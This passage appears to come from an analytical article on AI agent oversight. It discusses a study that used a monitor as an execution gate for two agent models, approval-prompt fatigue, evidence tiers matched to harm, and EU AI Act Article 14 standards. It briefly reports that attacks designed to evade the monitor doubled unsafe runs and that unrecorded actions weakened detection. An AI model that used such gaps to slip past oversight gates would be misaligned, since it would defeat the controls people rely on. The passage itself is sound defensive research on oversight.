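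Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their ledger separately from the people who used the screen. In one test, they ran it at 120 points in a workflow where the next action would break the user's rules. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points where the action was allowed, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

Like people, the monitor had more trouble with violations that depend on history. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It caught only 48 of the 80 when the researchers stopped it from tracking which files came from which, and 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps.

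They then used the monitor as an execution gate for two small language models acting as agents. With the gate off, the software approved every action, like a reviewer who never refuses. With it on, the software blocked every alert and every "unknown":

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs with an unsafe effect, gate off | 52 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
| Malicious runs with an unsafe effect, gate on | 6 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
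| Benign runs completed, gate off | 104 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Benign runs completed, gate on | 100 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten unsafe effects, but each agent also lost four benign runs. That is a strong result for a gate, though it comes from 24 attack templates that the researchers wrote themselves. Attacks designed to get around the monitor raised Agent A's unsafe runs from 6 to 12.

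The monitor also needs a complete record. When some of the agent's actions went unrecorded, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%. Unsafe runs rose only from 6 to 8, probably because the gate blocks whatever it can't trace. Legitimate work suffered more, with the share of benign runs completed falling from 83.3% to 76.7%. A company might then be tempted to allow actions the gate can't trace, which would remove much of the protection.

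Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This seems a better use of people than asking them to repeat the gate's work, but it could produce a lot of prompts. The monitor returned "unknown" for 5% of the violations and 1.7% of the allowed actions. If those rates held in an office where one request in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers would see over 300 legitimate unknowns for each harmful one. (The 1.7% comes from two cases, so the true number could be very different.)

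No people took part in this evaluation, so it doesn't measure what a reviewer would add. The user study can't be used to estimate this, because its ledger showed people only correct statements about the consequences, and there is no such statement to show when the monitor misses a violation. People using the ledger approved 24% of unsafe requests, and the gate lets 5.8% of violations through (7 of 120). Multiplying these rates suggests that 1.4% of violations would get past both the gate and the reviewer, but the figure would be 5.8% if reviewers caught none of the violations the gate missed.

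The system also has to tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw. If any of them changes, it has to ask again, because otherwise it can execute an action that nobody approved.

### More evidence for higher stakes

Testing every prompt as if lives depended on it would be wasteful. The table is a proposal for matching the evidence to the harm, and uses the test stages from the previous section:

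| What the prompt protects against | Example | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | The agent asks which of two restaurants to book | A few likely users understand the question |
| Harm that people can easily undo | It edits a shared document that keeps old versions | Bench tests showing that both refusal and undo work, and a small user test |
| Harm that is hard to undo, with other protections in place | It emails an invoice file after a gate has checked it | A controlled experiment that includes requests the gate missed, then a field pilot |
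| Irreversible harm, with no other barrier | It pays a large sum into a new account | All of the above, a realistic simulation with rare faults, an independent judge of the results, and continued testing after release |

For the first row, the deployer doesn't need to claim any safety benefit. In the second, most of the protection comes from being able to undo the action, which works only if somebody notices in time. If a service keeps deleted files for 30 days and nobody notices that a file is missing until day 31, the deletion belongs in a lower row.

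A deployer can sometimes move an action up the table with less effort than it would take to test the prompt. Holding outgoing email for an hour gives someone a chance to cancel it, and a spending limit keeps possible losses small.

In the last row, the deployer should work out how good reviewers have to be before testing them. If the agent would propose D harmful payments a year, each costing an average of L, and the company can bear an annual loss of B, the highest acceptable unsafe approval rate is:

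B / (D × L)

A company that faces 10 harmful payment requests a year, at $50,000 each, and can bear $25,000 in annual losses can tolerate an unsafe approval rate of 5%. By the earlier calculation, reviewers would have to refuse 59 independent harmful requests in a row to demonstrate that rate. In the approval-prompt studies so far, the lowest unsafe approval rate for any interface was 24%. On present evidence, a company facing this kind of loss shouldn't rely on an approval prompt as the last barrier. It can add a gate or have a person make the payment.

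Perhaps only a few confirmation prompts need this much evidence. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, and many of those would do little damage.

### Changes that void the evidence

A test result applies to the system and people the deployer tested. After any of four kinds of change, the deployer should stop crediting reviewers as a safeguard until it has repeated the affected tests.

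A new model is the most obvious reason to retest, because different mistakes may get past the gate even if the gate and prompt stay the same. In the ledger evaluation, Agent A proposed an unsafe action in 58 malicious runs and Agent B in 64, with the same instructions and tools. The deployer should collect a new set of mistakes that the gate misses and test reviewers on them. It should do the same when the gate's rules change.

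New tools can leave gaps in the record that both the gate and the screen depend on. If the agent gets access to a chat service and the software doesn't log what the agent copies there, the deployer has introduced partial telemetry. In that case the bench tests come first, because there is little point in testing reviewers on a display that lacks the evidence.

A new group of users may not know what the tested group knew. An accountant may see at once that an auditor shouldn't receive individual invoices, while a temporary worker may not. A deployer can often keep its bench results but needs a new test with the new group. Ordinary turnover is harder to judge. Replacing one trained accountant with another probably doesn't matter, but replacing most of the team might.

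An increase in approval requests is the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same. People who answer a prompt carefully 10 times a day may pay much less attention when they see it 100 times a day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused a dangerous command far less often after 50 prompts. The deployer can set a limit in advance, such as 40 requests per person per day, and treat its test results as expired if the average exceeds it.

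### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants falls within Annex III, while one that reconciles supplier invoices probably falls outside both groups.

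Adding an approval prompt doesn't exempt a company from these rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The draft also treats several connected agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which supports asking for more evidence when the stakes are higher. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

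The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight described earlier, but the article doesn't set a maximum error rate or describe a test. The requirement about automation bias seems especially weak, because reviewers can know that people over-trust machines and still approve the raw invoice rows. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer that doubles its reviewers' workload could make the bias worse even if the provider's product stays the same.

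Article 14 comes closest to mandating approval in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Correlated errors can weaken this safeguard too. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of false matches, both miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they always miss the same ones, for example because the same poor photographs mislead them.

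#### Later dates and missing standards

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the timetable. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Commission's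 *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the ten subjects the Commission asked them to cover.

Only one of these standards, EN 18286, had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and controls its work (CEN and CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A company could follow it closely without finding out whether any of its reviewers catch harmful requests.

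The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft's contents list is promising. It includes sections on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overload, limits on residual risk, and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. It also has a section on keeping reviewers independent of each other under the two-person rule.

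If "testing for automation bias" in the final text means planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch, companies will have a reason to run the kind of study this field lacks. But if they only have to document a procedure, they could gain the legal presumption without knowing how their reviewers perform.

How the oversight standard is finalised may also matter. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they use this measure for the oversight standard, a weakness pointed out during the enquiry could remain in the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman had asked the Commission to be more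 open about how these standards are developed.

ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, was also under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

### Checklists or experiments?

Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall between two extremes. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has received adequate training and been made aware of automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions.

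Checklists are much cheaper than testing, and auditors already use them for other products. But Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist has no natural limit on what it could include, from an overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift. A company could complete a long checklist and still have reviewers who approve half of the unsafe requests.

An experiment can detect that failure, but it needs people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction to design it, run it and interpret the results. One study may not be enough, and Langer and colleagues suggest that some requirements may need to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They don't estimate the resources required, but in the accounting firm's example, the simulation alone would occupy 60 staff for five days, or 300 working days in total, while an auditor might finish a checklist in one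 day.

Langer and colleagues worry that vague requirements will leave small firms unsure whether they comply, and that some will give up on using AI as a result. Requiring each small firm to run a full trial could also lead some to give up.

Experiments are also less useful when people disagree about what counts as an error. Researchers can plant a wrong payment to test whether reviewers catch it, because everyone agrees that it's wrong. A hiring system is harder to test this way, because it can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

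Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, for example when there is a stop button but it doesn't stop the agent. It seems better to choose the method by the type of claim. An auditor can check from documents that training took place and that somebody has the authority to refuse, but needs a bench test to check that the stop button works. Finding out whether people notice a bad request requires testing with people, at least when the harm would be hard to undo.

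The cost also looks more reasonable if companies share it. A vendor could run the large experiment once and publish both error rates, the scenarios and the conditions. Each deployer would then check whether its users, tools and workload match those conditions, and run a smaller test where they don't. Article 14 divides oversight measures between provider and deployer, so this would fit the law's structure, though the article doesn't require it.

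### Should a person have to approve every action?

One view is that requiring approval for every action slows people down without improving safety, because their attention is limited and most of what an agent does is harmless. If an agent takes 200 actions a day, reviewing all of them at the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision would take about 1.8 hours. If 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, reviewing only the irreversible ones would take less than a minute. People asked to review every action will probably skim or turn the prompts off.

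Mandatory approval also has serious arguments in its favor. A rule about which actions need approval can be wrong; the invoice request, for example, looked routine. If the agent has to ask about everything, no harmful action can run without approval because somebody misclassified it. Approval also slows the agent to a person's speed, which limits the damage it can do in an hour even if the reviewer isn't paying attention. An auditor can easily verify that every action had an approval.

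The last two advantages are weaker than they look. A limit on the number of actions per hour would slow the agent just as well without using anyone's time. A complete set of approvals proves only that somebody pressed the button. The first advantage is real, and how much it is worth depends on two quantities that a deployer could measure. Let q be the share of harmful actions that fall in the categories the agent would ask about. Asking selectively stops more harm than asking about everything if:

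q > (catch rate when asked about everything) / (catch rate when asked selectively)

In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rates were 5% after many prompts and 17% after few, a ratio of about 0.3. At those rates, asking selectively would be better as long as the chosen categories contained more than about 30% of the harm. That seems easy to achieve for a deployer that asks about payments, deletions and anything sent outside the company.

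However, this assumes that people look more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Yan's study gives a reason not to assume this, since people who wrote standing rules saw fewer prompts but approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about. If selective prompts don't raise the catch rate, the ratio is 1 or higher, and asking about everything stops at least as much harm as asking selectively.

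The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that a person must approve every action, and it doesn't show that cutting prompts is safe on its own. Requiring approval for actions that are hard to undo is easier to defend, because mistakes there do more harm and the requests are few enough for people to read properly. For other actions, adding a gate, an undo function or narrower permissions will usually be more worthwhile than adding another prompt. A deployer that wants to remove prompts should first compare how much harm occurs with and without them, using the same agent and the same gate.
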